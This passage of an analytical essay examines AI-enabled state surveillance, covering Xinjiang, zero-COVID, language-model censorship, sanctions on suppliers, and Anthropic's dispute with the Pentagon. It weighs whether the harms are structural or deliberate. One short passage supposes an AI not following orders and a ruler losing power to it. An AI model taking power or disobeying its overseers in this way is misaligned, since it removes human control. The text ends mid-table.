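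They also point to China's algorithm registry. Since March 2022, large online platforms have had to give the internet regulator details of recommendation systems that could affect public opinion or mobilise people, and to update the filings when those systems change. The registry is good evidence that Beijing cares how companies set up their software, but weaker evidence about police thresholds, because a system that recommends videos is very different from one that chooses whom to detain.

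### Zero-COVID and the white paper protests

The research summarized in the University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"* uses the end of China's zero-COVID policy as its main historical example. For nearly three years, local officials rigidly enforced lockdowns and other controls. In November 2022, protests spread across the country, and many people held up blank sheets of paper, whose meaning was clear even though they contained no words to censor. On 7 December, Beijing announced the most sweeping relaxation of the rules up to then. The summary describes the earlier controls as broad, AI-enabled monitoring that caused unrest by flagging huge numbers of people as risks.

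The episode does show that heavy surveillance couldn't prevent a national protest movement. Carrozza and colleagues write that opposition to the lockdowns grew over months despite extensive censorship and surveillance. Associated Press reporters called the protests the sharpest public rebuke of China's leaders since Tiananmen Square in 1989.

The lockdown case is less convincing as an example of badly calibrated software. The health monitoring was supposed to find people who might be infected, not people who might rebel. Lockdowns also confined whole neighbourhoods on purpose, so much of the anger was about the policy rather than mistakes in applying it. A perfectly accurate system would still have left millions of people shut in their homes. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves mention growing economic and administrative strain, which might have ended the policy without any protests.

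Another incident from 2022 looks like deliberate misuse. Hundreds of people went to Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, to demand access to money that banks there had frozen. According to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing about AI, protesters' health codes turned red when they tried to enter railway stations and hotels. Many people suspected that officials had changed the codes to keep the protesters away. If so, the red codes were not errors, and changing the system's threshold for flagging people would not have prevented them.

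The protests also show that a government can fail to prevent unrest and still stay in power. Surveillance didn't stop them, but the government survived, partly by giving protesters much of what they wanted. China has seen more protest since then. Carrozza and colleagues cite the China Dissent Monitor, a database of protests, which shows dissent still rising as digital control has deepened, though they acknowledge that there might have been even more without surveillance. Many of these protests concern unpaid wages, seized land or local corruption, and may not pose a great threat to the national leadership.

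### When the dilemma matters less

False alarms constrain a ruler only if they have consequences for the ruler. In Xinjiang, officials were reportedly willing to detain thousands of innocent people rather than miss one criminal. Uyghurs were a closely guarded minority with little power to punish Beijing for this. The lockdowns, by contrast, angered people throughout the country. So the dilemma probably constrains governments least when they target the groups they already treat worst.

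False alarms can even help a ruler. Governments benefit if people believe that surveillance is all-seeing. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. An arrest that seems arbitrary may frighten people as much as an accurate one. But people may also conclude that staying out of politics doesn't keep them safe, in which case they have less to lose by protesting.

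A quick second check can also shrink the problem. Suppose police in the invented city use the first setting, then look more closely at all 10,089 people it flags. If this check keeps 90% of the organisers and clears 95% of the others, police are left with 81 organisers and about 500 harmless people. They catch more organisers and bother fewer innocent people than they would with the second setting. At half an hour per check, the work would occupy about three officers for a year. Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that some trade-off always remains, but it can become small enough for a ruler to accept.

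A second check helps only if it uses different information from the first and the person doing it has a reason to clear people. Officers in Xinjiang checked every alert, but they had arrest quotas to meet and therefore little reason to let anyone go.

A lack of good data may be harder for a ruler to fix. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the abstract of a paper on the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma": frightened people hide their opinions, so the more a government represses, the less its software can learn from what people write. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, an interview with Truex, the political scientist Molly Roberts attributes this idea to Eddie Yang of Purdue University. Yang argues that the weakness is most dangerous in a crisis, when people suddenly say things the software has rarely seen, and the blank sheets of paper fit this argument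 well.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, use a formal model to examine the old idea that repression makes a ruler less secure by hiding discontent. They point out that when a government is very repressive, its opponents also struggle to tell how unpopular the ruler is, so people who would join a revolt if they knew how many others agreed with them may stay at home.

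### Can language models replace the analysts?

In December 2018, US general Alexus Grynkewich wrote in opening remarks to the collection by Ahmed and colleagues that AI surveillance was "currently limited by a need for extensive human involvement". Software could match a face, but people still had to read messages, notice what mattered and explain it to a superior. Language models can now do much of this work.

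AI could greatly reduce the cost of reading people's messages. Suppose each of the million people in the invented city writes 50 messages a day, averaging 30 words, for a total of 1.5 billion words. An analyst who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so reading everything would take 12,500 analysts, or more than 1% of the population. If a small language model costs 20 cents per million words, it could read everything for $300 a day. The price is invented, but even at 100 times that price the model would be far cheaper than the analysts. Police would still need access to the messages, which encryption can prevent.

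Chinese organisations have begun to use language models in this way. Weber found that the models were starting to take over sifting data in police command centres, and the leaked Geedge documents describe plans to use them to profile individuals. Law (2026) writes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that powerful AI systems now support censorship by both the state and private companies.

However, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's 2025 review of Chinese job postings found that human censors were still needed for their political and cultural judgement. This may be due to the law as much as to the limits of the technology. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that Chinese rules for generative AI services require human review of politically sensitive functions. Companies may also want an employee to blame if they get into trouble for missing a forbidden post. Job postings are therefore a poor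 guide to what the models could do if the government trusted them.

Some researchers doubt that the net effect will favour governments. Jennifer Pan, a Stanford political scientist interviewed by Truex, points out that language models also produce huge amounts of text for police to sort through. She doesn't know whether their work will become easier or harder overall. Roberts thinks automation could reduce a government's dependence on officials with their own interests, but expects activists to adapt, as they did to earlier forms of censorship.

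Censorship can also make the models less useful. Pan was asking DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, about visiting a section of the Great Wall when the conversation touched on Mao Zedong, and the whole chat was deleted. Roberts found that DeepSeek refused to answer some questions about Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. A model that avoids politics would be bad at political policing. But Pan also found that some of the censorship happens in the app, outside the model, so police who run their own copy of the model could leave that part out. They would find it much harder to make up for years of self-censorship in the texts the model learned from.

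However accurate AI surveillance becomes, people still have to make the arrests. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that authoritarian rulers still depend on people to use force, and that these people can shirk, disobey or defect. Better surveillance could help a ruler watch his own police, as the app in Xinjiang did, but somebody would still have to punish the disloyal officers.

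The limit Grynkewich described has therefore weakened a great deal for reading and sorting, but much less for enforcement. It is also unclear how many analysts police forces have replaced. Security services rarely publish such figures, and a force with cheaper analysis might keep its staff and watch more people.

### Could far more capable AI make such rule permanent?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that AI surveillance could make authoritarian governments last longer. In an essay quoted by Truex, he writes that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. AI-enabled autocracies, he argues, would not have those limits. Dafoe's 2018 warning about "robust totalitarianism" rested partly on the same idea.

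The claim that surveillance could make authoritarian rule permanent is much stronger than the claim that it prolongs it. At a constant risk of 3.7% a year, a dictatorship lasts about 27 years on average. The more favourable comparison by Frantz and colleagues would imply a risk roughly a third lower, which extends the average to about 42 years. To have a 90% chance of surviving a century, a dictatorship would need an annual risk of only about 0.1%, roughly one thirty-fifth of the actual average. Better surveillance of protesters could not achieve this by itself, because governments also fall in other ways.

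The argument therefore holds only if AI can guard against nearly every way a government can fall. Surveillance would have to find organisers before they could act, and armed machines would have to replace soldiers who might refuse to shoot. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an essay from Georgetown University, adds the prediction that if AI replaces most human labour, wealth will become more concentrated and civil society less able to resist. Workers can't threaten a ruler with a strike if he doesn't need their labour. He would also have less reason to keep them healthy or educated, much as Xu argued that surveillance weakens the case for public services.

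The ruler would also have to keep control of the machines. A ruler who replaces 100,000 soldiers with software no longer needs the soldiers' consent, but depends on whoever can update the software or switch it off. A few engineers might then be able to stage a coup that would otherwise require several generals. The AI might also not follow orders as intended, and the ruler could lose power to it. When the ruler dies, several heirs may claim control of the same system.

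The argument also assumes that governments will gain more from AI than everyone else does. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, consider AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They think such AI could push societies towards a "despotic Leviathan", a state with overwhelming power over its people. But they also think that if it spreads widely, companies and other groups could become so powerful that the state loses its authority. Foreign governments matter too, because a state that is safe from its own people can still lose a war.

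None of these assumptions is absurd, and AI has improved so quickly that it would be unwise to dismiss them because of the limits of today's systems. But current evidence can neither confirm nor refute them. The survival study found no clear effect, but its data end in 2017 and mostly concern censorship and monitoring. Xinjiang's crackdown required nearly 100,000 new police officers, so it can't show what would happen if machines did their work. The findings on facial recognition and unrest in China are more favourable to the argument, but limiting a surge of protest is a much smaller achievement than ruling forever.

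The calibration dilemma can't be relied on to rebut the argument either. It limits a ruler because people whom the police wrongly target can protest, strike or refuse to serve, and because officials and soldiers may sympathise with them. If machines replaced those workers and soldiers, false alarms would be just as common but would harm the ruler much less.

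## Did restricting particular governments and companies reduce the harm?

Since 2019, the US government has cut off companies that supplied Xinjiang's police and punished officials who ran the crackdown there. Some American companies have also refused to sell surveillance tools, or limited what governments may do with them. These cases provide a rough version of the single-actor test. Stopping a few culpable actors should reduce the harm if they drive it, but if others step in and the surveillance continues, the cause is probably structural.

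A restricted company or official may change their behavior, someone else may take over the work, or nothing may change. It is often hard to tell which happened, because governments and companies publish little about surveillance contracts.

### Cutting off Xinjiang's suppliers

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List*, 2019). Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang, according to WorldECR (2019), a trade journal on export controls. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu.

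The listing required anyone supplying these companies with hardware, software or technology covered by American export rules to get a licence, wherever the sale took place. It did not fine the companies or stop them from selling cameras. JD Supra, a legal publisher, warned exporters that the government would probably refuse to grant one. The commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, said the aim was to ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations", as reported in Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*. That aim is narrower than ending the repression, because it could be met even if Xinjiang's police bought Chinese equipment instead.

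Hikvision's annual reports show that its revenue grew from about 50 billion yuan in 2018, the last full year before the listing, to about 92 billion yuan (roughly $13 billion) in 2024. Annual growth slowed from about 19% in 2018 to less than 4% in 2024, but the pandemic, a property slump and local governments' lack of money also hurt Chinese camera makers. Revenue is a poor measure of repression, since Hikvision also sells to shops, factories and foreign customers.

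SenseTime's business changed more. By 2024 it earned most of its revenue from generative AI, and "smart city" work had shrunk from nearly half of its sales in 2021 to a small share. But local governments were paying late, which probably gave SenseTime a good commercial reason to leave that business even without American restrictions.

The clearest change in conduct, though a smaller one, came after March 2023, when the US listed five Hikvision subsidiaries in Xinjiang. In December 2024, Hikvision disclosed that it had ended their contracts there. The timing suggests that the pressure influenced the company. But surveillance in Xinjiang may not have decreased, because the authorities could keep running the cameras without Hikvision or hire another firm.

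The restrictions also ended Nvidia's and Intel's work with China's biggest surveillance companies, but by then Chinese firms had spent years learning from American technology. Imposing them in 2009, when Chinese firms depended much more on that technology and would have had more trouble replacing it, might have delayed the Xinjiang platform considerably.

The effect of restricting a company also depends on what it supplies. China has thousands of facial recognition firms, but very few companies anywhere can make the most advanced chips. Geedge, the firewall exporter, was short of such chips by 2024. The most likely cause is the controls the United States introduced in 2022 on chip sales to all of China. These controls seem to have held back some of the most ambitious profiling, though Geedge kept selling its filtering equipment.

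These restrictions could not have prevented the mass detentions of 2017 and 2018, which came before the listing. Outsiders know so little about the Xinjiang platform after 2018 that they cannot say whether losing American parts made it work worse.

### Punishing the officials

On 9 July 2020 the US imposed sanctions on Chen Quanguo, Xinjiang's party secretary, three other current or former officials, and the regional police bureau. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Chinese Entity and Officials* (2020) names among them Zhu Hailun, the security chief who wrote instructions on the platform's bulletins. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *US sanctions top Chinese official over Xinjiang crackdown* explains that such sanctions freeze any assets in the US and forbid Americans to do business with the people named. The US also barred Chen, Zhu and the police bureau's director, Wang Mingshan, from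 entering the country. These measures may have little effect on an official with no money or family in America.

Later that month the US Treasury also sanctioned the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation, and two of its current or former officials. In March 2021 the US sanctioned two more people, while the EU, Britain and Canada took similar measures. One was Chen Mingguo, whom the law firm Willkie (2021) identifies as the director of the Xinjiang police bureau. The US had sanctioned Wang Mingshan the previous July, when he held the same post.

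There is no evidence that the sanctions caused this change of director, and the party regularly moves its officials around. Beijing does not seem to have regarded the sanctions as a disgrace. Wang Junzheng, the other person sanctioned in March 2021, became party secretary of Tibet that October. Chen Quanguo stayed in charge of Xinjiang until December 2021, almost a year and a half after the US sanctioned him, when Ma Xingrui replaced him.

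Associated Press reporters who visited Xinjiang in 2021 found that the authorities had scaled back many of the most visible controls. But the Chinese government had announced in December 2019, seven months before the first sanctions on officials, that everyone in the camps had "graduated". Foreign pressure may have contributed, and the authorities may also have eased controls because employing so many police was expensive and the courts had by then sent many people to prison. Travel restrictions were still widespread in 2025.

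The officials changed but much of the system remained, as one would expect if Chen was replaceable. The sanctions are a weaker test of whether one person was responsible for the harm, because the US did not sanction Xi Jinping, who supported the crackdown along with the central leadership. Replacing the people who carried out a policy can't show what would have happened if the people who ordered it had decided differently.

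### Companies that stopped selling to the police

In June 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd and protests spread across the US, three large technology companies withdrew from police facial recognition within four days. IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until a national law governed its use.

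Some customers lost a tool. For example, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early police customer of Amazon's, stopped using Rekognition. But none of the three companies dominated this market, and specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI stayed in it. Clearview searches billions of photographs copied from websites and social media. In 2023 its chief executive told the BBC that the company had run nearly a million searches for American police.

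IBM's withdrawal from facial recognition was also only partial. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract for a British government biometrics platform that would let police and immigration officials match faces. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 commitment because the platform was not for mass surveillance. Matching a suspect's photograph is different from scanning a crowd, but people who heard in 2020 that IBM was leaving facial recognition might reasonably have expected it to refuse such a contract.

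The sellers changed their conduct, but the police could mostly buy from others. Without a national count of face searches by American police before and after June 2020, we cannot tell whether the refusals reduced the total. They may have slowed the spread of the technology to small forces that already used Amazon's cloud and could have added Rekognition cheaply and easily, but they did not stop immigration agents from scanning faces on the street six years later.

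### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The AI company Anthropic instead kept a customer but forbade particular uses. Its terms for the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. They allowed many other uses, including analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these facts as undisputed.

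In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei (2026) argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that any mass domestic surveillance that is legal is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that the military must have full access for every lawful purpose and that no company should be able to veto its operations. Hegseth had a point about who should make military decisions in a democracy, but a promise to obey the law offers little protection against surveillance that the law does not prohibit.

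At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. He said that if Anthropic didn't agree within three days, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused and offered to help the department move to another provider. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

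The Department of War quickly found replacements for Anthropic. OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work the same day and published an account of it the next. In May the department announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Oracle and a start-up called Reflection would supply its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Google's agreement reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters story carried by Hiru News. The department planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September, according to a government lawyer quoted in Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

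The government still had some interest in Anthropic. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, his chief negotiator wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". The district court also cited news reports from April that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

### Did the limits on surveillance survive?

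A replacement supplier can keep some of its predecessor's conditions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists a ban on mass domestic surveillance as one of three "red lines". On 2 March the company added wording that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data the government buys, a kind of data Anthropic had worried about. OpenAI also said the NSA and the department's other intelligence agencies could not use its services without a new agreement.

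OpenAI may be better able than Anthropic to enforce its limits. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical way to enforce its terms, so its ban on surveillance depended on the department choosing to comply. OpenAI runs its models in the cloud with its own safety software, and says this lets it check independently that nobody violates its limits.

Critics doubted that the wording was strong enough. Tech Policy Press asked how a ban on "deliberate" and "intentional" surveillance would apply when the military collects Americans' data incidentally, as part of a larger set. Fortune (2026) pointed out that what counts as lawful can change. OpenAI replied that its contract holds the department to surveillance laws and policies as they exist today, even if they change later. The contract extracts it published name those laws but do not clearly bind the department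 to their current versions.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the refusal reduced any harm, because the full contracts are not public. In July, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth for the facts needed to judge this: the contracts' terms, whether the department had offered any rival narrower terms than it offered Anthropic, and whether it used AI to analyse bulk data on Americans or planned to. According to OpenAI, the department regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it. If so, the dispute was about who gets to decide, and there may have been no surveillance to prevent.

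Anthropic's refusal may still have improved OpenAI's terms, since OpenAI strengthened them days after the dispute became front-page news. OpenAI could also have been responding to its employees or customers, or following its existing principles. By the single-actor test, Anthropic was replaceable as a supplier, but part of its condition remained in OpenAI's written terms.

### The price of refusing

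Anthropic sued, and two courts ruled differently because the department had designated it under two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". She stressed that the department could choose another vendor, so the ruling did not restore Anthropic's contract.

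In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's support for AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces its own limits is not the sort of danger the law was meant to cover (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

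Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree. Neither ruling decides whether the military may use AI to watch Americans.

The government's punishment of Anthropic complicates the test. When Amazon stopped selling Rekognition to the police, other companies could serve them for ordinary commercial reasons. Anthropic's rivals had those reasons too, but they had also seen the president order every federal agency to drop Anthropic after it refused. On Lin's reading of the evidence, the government was deliberately making refusal more damaging for everyone. Even on the majority's reading, a supplier now knows that it can lose far more than one contract by insisting on such a term. Rivals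 may therefore have been willing to step in partly because of pressure from one identifiable government.

### Perhaps nobody enforced the restrictions

If surveillance continues after a restriction that nobody enforced, that doesn't show that the cause is structural, because the restriction never removed the supplier.

The restrictions on Xinjiang's suppliers had large gaps. Dell and VMware were still selling to police in Xinjiang and Tibet in 2022, although the US had listed 20 police bodies in Xinjiang in 2019. Some of these sales may have been legal, since the 2019 listings named particular bodies in Xinjiang and none in Tibet. SenseTime told investors in 2021 that its listing applied only to one Beijing subsidiary. The US did not extend listings automatically to majority-owned subsidiaries until September 2025, and it suspended that rule within weeks. Companies may also be able to rent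 advanced chips that they can't buy. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that iFlytek, a voice recognition company listed in 2019, was renting Nvidia chips.

Xinjiang shows signs of both weak enforcement, since American software is still in use there, and replacement, since newer Chinese products are used alongside it. Geedge's shortage of chips also suggests that tighter controls on goods with few makers can achieve more than the 2019 listing did. The disappointing results of that listing are therefore weak evidence for a structural cause.

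Poor enforcement explains much less about the sellers who left voluntarily. Amazon stopped selling Rekognition to police, and Sandvine left Pakistan. Stricter enforcement would have made no difference in either case, because the seller had already left and the customer could turn to another one.

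## Is the harm structural, deliberate misuse or both?

Governments have mostly been able to replace one supplier of surveillance technology with another, which suggests a structural cause. But they still choose to buy the technology, and officials decide whom to watch. The evidence seems to support both structural and deliberate explanations, and whether these conflict depends on what each one explains.

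### The case for misuse

In the worst cases, particular people intended and ordered the repression. Xi Jinping demanded a crackdown in Xinjiang, and Zhu Hailun handwrote instructions on the platform's bulletins. According to Ugandan security officials, President Museveni wanted Bobi Wine's messages read. Hungary's parliament voted to let police identify people at banned marches.

These people could have chosen differently, as others did. The US Congress defunded Total Information Awareness, and Amsterdam abandoned SlimmeCheck. At least 75 countries had AI surveillance by 2019, but very few ran anything like Xinjiang's camps. If the technology or its price determined what governments did, we would expect them to have acted much more alike.

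Structural accounts also tend to rely on competition. For example, Uber's engineers switched off the emergency brake partly because they feared looking bad beside their rivals. A reader of Dafoe's 2020 essay objected that governments, which caused much of the loss of privacy, don't directly face strong competitive pressure. No rival country would have overtaken China if Beijing had left the Uyghurs alone. The crackdown took a huge amount of labour and brought foreign sanctions, so it is hard to explain as a way of keeping up with rivals.

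Calling repression structural can also give officials an excuse. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable* (2025), Dafoe describes social constructivists, historians and sociologists who explain technology through people's decisions and ideas. Applied to AI, their position is that calling its development inevitable deprives citizens of the power to imagine alternatives. The same objection applies to an interior minister who defends a crackdown by claiming that any government with the same surveillance cameras would have done it.

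Deliberate misuse explains well who repressed whom, but not as well why so many governments with different leaders and aims bought similar systems within about a decade.

### The case for structure

A fall in the cost of surveillance can change many rulers' decisions at once. Suppose that, among 100 rulers, one would pay up to $1 to watch an ordinary citizen, the next up to $2, and so on up to $100. If watching costs $90, 11 of them do it. If it costs $20, 81 do. All 81 want to watch their people, but the 70 additional rulers do it because the price fell, not because they want it more than before.

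The price also affects how likely it is that replacing a ruler would end the surveillance. Suppose a ruler who watches the population loses power, and the successor is equally likely to resemble any of the other 99. The chance that the successor also watches people is about 10% at $90 and about 81% at $20. The same ruler's surveillance therefore looks like misuse when it is expensive and more like a structural harm when it is cheap. Real successors often come from the same party or family, which would probably raise both figures.

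This argument assumes that the cost of watching each person has fallen, which nobody has measured directly. It also doesn't show that governments would use the cameras in the same way. But differences in how governments behave don't refute it, because rulers can respond to the same cost while differing in how much they fear their opponents.

Surveillance tools can also improve without anyone planning it. Chinese firms with police contracts went on to write more software, including software for shops, and some of what they learned could improve later police systems. The argument that the harm is structural is weaker here, because the Chinese government supplies the contracts and much of the data.

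Crises can push different kinds of governments toward AI surveillance. Sania and colleagues found that security crises were an important reason for the IJOP, Flock's number-plate cameras and Lavender. After an attack or a crime wave, leaders may fear being blamed for the next one if they refuse new tools.

Once a surveillance system exists, it may attract new uses. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* (2025) argues that large stores of data never stay limited to innocent purposes, because they tempt anyone who wants power over a society. "Never" is too strong, since the software British police use deletes the biometric data of passers-by who are not on a watchlist. But Moscow's authorities presented Sfera as an easier way to pay for the metro, and police then used it to find protesters. The fare system had already covered most of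 the cost of this surveillance.

### Does competition force rulers to repress?

Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, offers a broader structural theory. A well-known argument against technological determinism, the view that technology largely drives history, is that technology only opens a door. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that military and economic competition then "forces us through". A group can ignore a useful technology until a rival adopts it, but then it must adopt it too or risk losing resources to the rival.

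His main example is Japan, whose choice to give up firearms lasted only as long as stronger countries left it alone. Its Tokugawa rulers gave them up for roughly 200 years and paid gunsmiths not to make them. In 1853 American steamships arrived with cannon to demand trade. Japan then went through about 15 years of upheaval and set out to learn everything it could from Western industry.

Surveillance fits this theory only partly. Economic competition may well force countries to adopt computer vision, which is useful in factories, phones and hospitals. But foreign military threats don't force a government to track its dissidents, and a country that declines to do so doesn't obviously fall behind one that does. Dafoe also accepts that military competition has declined a great deal, though he thinks the fear of losing ground to an adversary still strongly influences domestic politics.

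Rulers do face competition at home from people who want to replace them. In a later reply to that reader, Dafoe described competitive pressure as how much extra investment improves one's chance of winning. In the simple version of Dragu and Lupu's model, raising the government's chance of stopping the opposition early by one percentage point lowers its risk of falling by d percentage points, where d is the opposition's effort. When the level of technology rises from 0.25 to 1, d rises from 0.24 to 0.50. By Dafoe's measure, the pressure to repress roughly doubles, even though the ruler's aims are the same.

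This partly answers the reader's objection, but it doesn't excuse the ruler. A president who loses an election can go home, so he is under less pressure than a company that may disappear if it loses to its rivals. An autocrat may be under much greater pressure, because he could face prison or death if he loses power, but he is often in that danger because of what he did to keep power.

If competition removed rulers who declined to use these tools, dictatorships with more digital repression should last longer than others. The study of dictatorships from 2001 to 2017 found no clear effect. It could easily have missed one, but there is still little evidence that rulers had to adopt these tools to survive. Competition is a better explanation for why the technology exists and tempts rulers than for any particular crackdown.

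Dafoe also observes that scholars who study decisions up close tend to conclude that people are in charge, while those who study long-run patterns lean towards determinism. He compares them to scientists who study waves. Some explain the waves by wind or thrown stones, while another notices that the water rises and falls with the Moon, and both explanations can be right.

Researchers may call the harm from surveillance structural or deliberate partly because of the kind of evidence they have. Much of what outsiders know about Xinjiang comes from leaked speeches, handwritten orders and interviews, which name people. Evidence on the spread of the technology comes from counts of countries and contracts. In a table of 1,636 deals, a ruler like Museveni would appear as a single line, without his reasons for buying.

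### Refusing to choose

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone use structure as a perspective, which lets one look for the incentives behind a purchase without denying that somebody wanted to repress people. They compare the idea to AI researcher Andrew Critch's "robust agent-agnostic process", roughly one that leads to the same result whichever agents take part. This idea works well for the market in surveillance tools, where sellers come and go, but less well for the decision to build the camps, which depended on a small group of leaders.

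In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger objects mainly to treating the two words as the only options. He argues that calling a disaster an accident absolves people who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests that they set out to do harm, when most were merely selfish enough to accept some risk to the world for a large personal benefit.

Krueger was writing about AI that might destroy humanity, which almost nobody wants. That premise doesn't hold for surveillance, because some rulers do want to crush their opponents, and "misuse" accurately describes what they do. His argument fits suppliers better. A company that sells cameras to a secret police force probably wants the money more than the arrests, though it can foresee the arrests.

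Calling a harm "structural" can obscure who is to blame. In a comment on *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, later lead author on Google DeepMind's safety paper, pointed out that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" suggests more strongly that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point. That suggestion is a serious drawback when describing Xinjiang, where the leaked documents name the people responsible.

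Kilian sorts structural risks by whether they start with existing social pressures, a new AI capability, or feedback loops in which society and technology keep changing each other. Chinese police procurement has elements of all three: promotion rules that reward officials for keeping the public calm, software that can pick a face out of a crowd, and contracts that pay for better software. Kilian admits that it is hard to separate these because it is often unclear which came first. He traces the underlying forces to trust, power and incentives, at every level from individuals to the whole world.

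This framework helps find places to intervene, because using it means looking for causes well before the arrest. It is much less useful for judging how structural a harm was, since trust, power and incentives play some part in nearly everything a government does.

Sania and colleagues describe AI-enabled authoritarianism as "distributed", meaning it results from choices by developers, administrators and users. For example, the developers of Sfera trained its face recognition partly on data from an app for doxxing (exposing people's private details). The system drew on passport and other administrative databases, Russian law exempted the police from its limits on biometric data, and police then arrested protesters. Sania and colleagues conclude that such harm is not inevitable, because people could have chosen differently at each stage.

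Many people can share responsibility for a harm without its cause being structural. If a system needs every one of those decisions, a single refusal could stop it, unless someone else steps in. If several companies could have supplied the software, one company's refusal achieves little. Many people share the blame in both cases, but only the second looks structural under the single-actor test.

### Degrees of intent

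A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* uses a legal scale that is finer than the division between structural harm and deliberate misuse. The top level is intent, where a person aims at the harm, and this is the only level the comment equates with misuse. A person with oblique intent has another aim but knows that the harm will follow. A reckless person knows that it may follow, and a negligent person should have known. In a true accident, nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

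Much of the harm from surveillance falls between intent and accident. The order to read Bobi Wine's messages was intentional. Xinjiang's officials accepted that they would detain thousands of innocent people to catch one criminal, so those detentions were at least a known side effect. A city that buys cameras to prevent theft, after warnings that police may use them against protesters, is taking a known risk. A council that never asks who else can search its number-plate records may simply be negligent.

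Suppliers are harder to classify, because their responsibility depends on what their staff knew and when. IBM says it did not contemplate misuse of its older systems. Even if that is true, it may still be at fault for not doing so, given that it was offering Chinese officials ways to prevent trouble just after the riots in Xinjiang. Neither "misuse" nor "accident" describes a failure to foresee misuse.

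Scale can also change how a harm is classified by making it foreseeable. A false alert is very unlikely for any one person who passes a British police camera, but the laboratory's highest estimate implies about 78 false alerts for the crowds in Croydon. Even if the true rate were ten times lower, the chance of none would be less than 1 in 1,000. The police can therefore foresee that the system will flag somebody wrongly, although they don't know whom. This may still be acceptable, since the law also considers whether a risk was reasonable, and a false alert often delays someone by only a few minutes.

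The scale also suggests a modest reform, which is to require a risk assessment before cameras are deployed. British police, for example, must consider whether the cameras might discourage lawful protest. Once they have written down that risk, they can no longer claim they didn't know about it, so the requirement can turn possible negligence into a conscious decision that a court can examine.

But the scale measures blame, so it can't show whether another official would have given the same order. It is also hard to apply to a government in which leaders intend the harm, engineers suspect it and clerks know nothing.

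*The AI risk repository* records several features of each risk separately instead of assigning a single label, including whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it comes before or after deployment. About 35% of the risks are intentional, 35% are unintentional and 30% fit neither description, so the first two categories alone would not cover them all. The figures reflect how earlier documents presented the risks, not how often the harms occur.

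### The three tests applied

The single-actor, intent and technology tests also keep separate questions apart.

| Case | Would the harm stay about the same if one actor behaved differently? | Did the decision makers want the repression? | Would the harm have been much smaller without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
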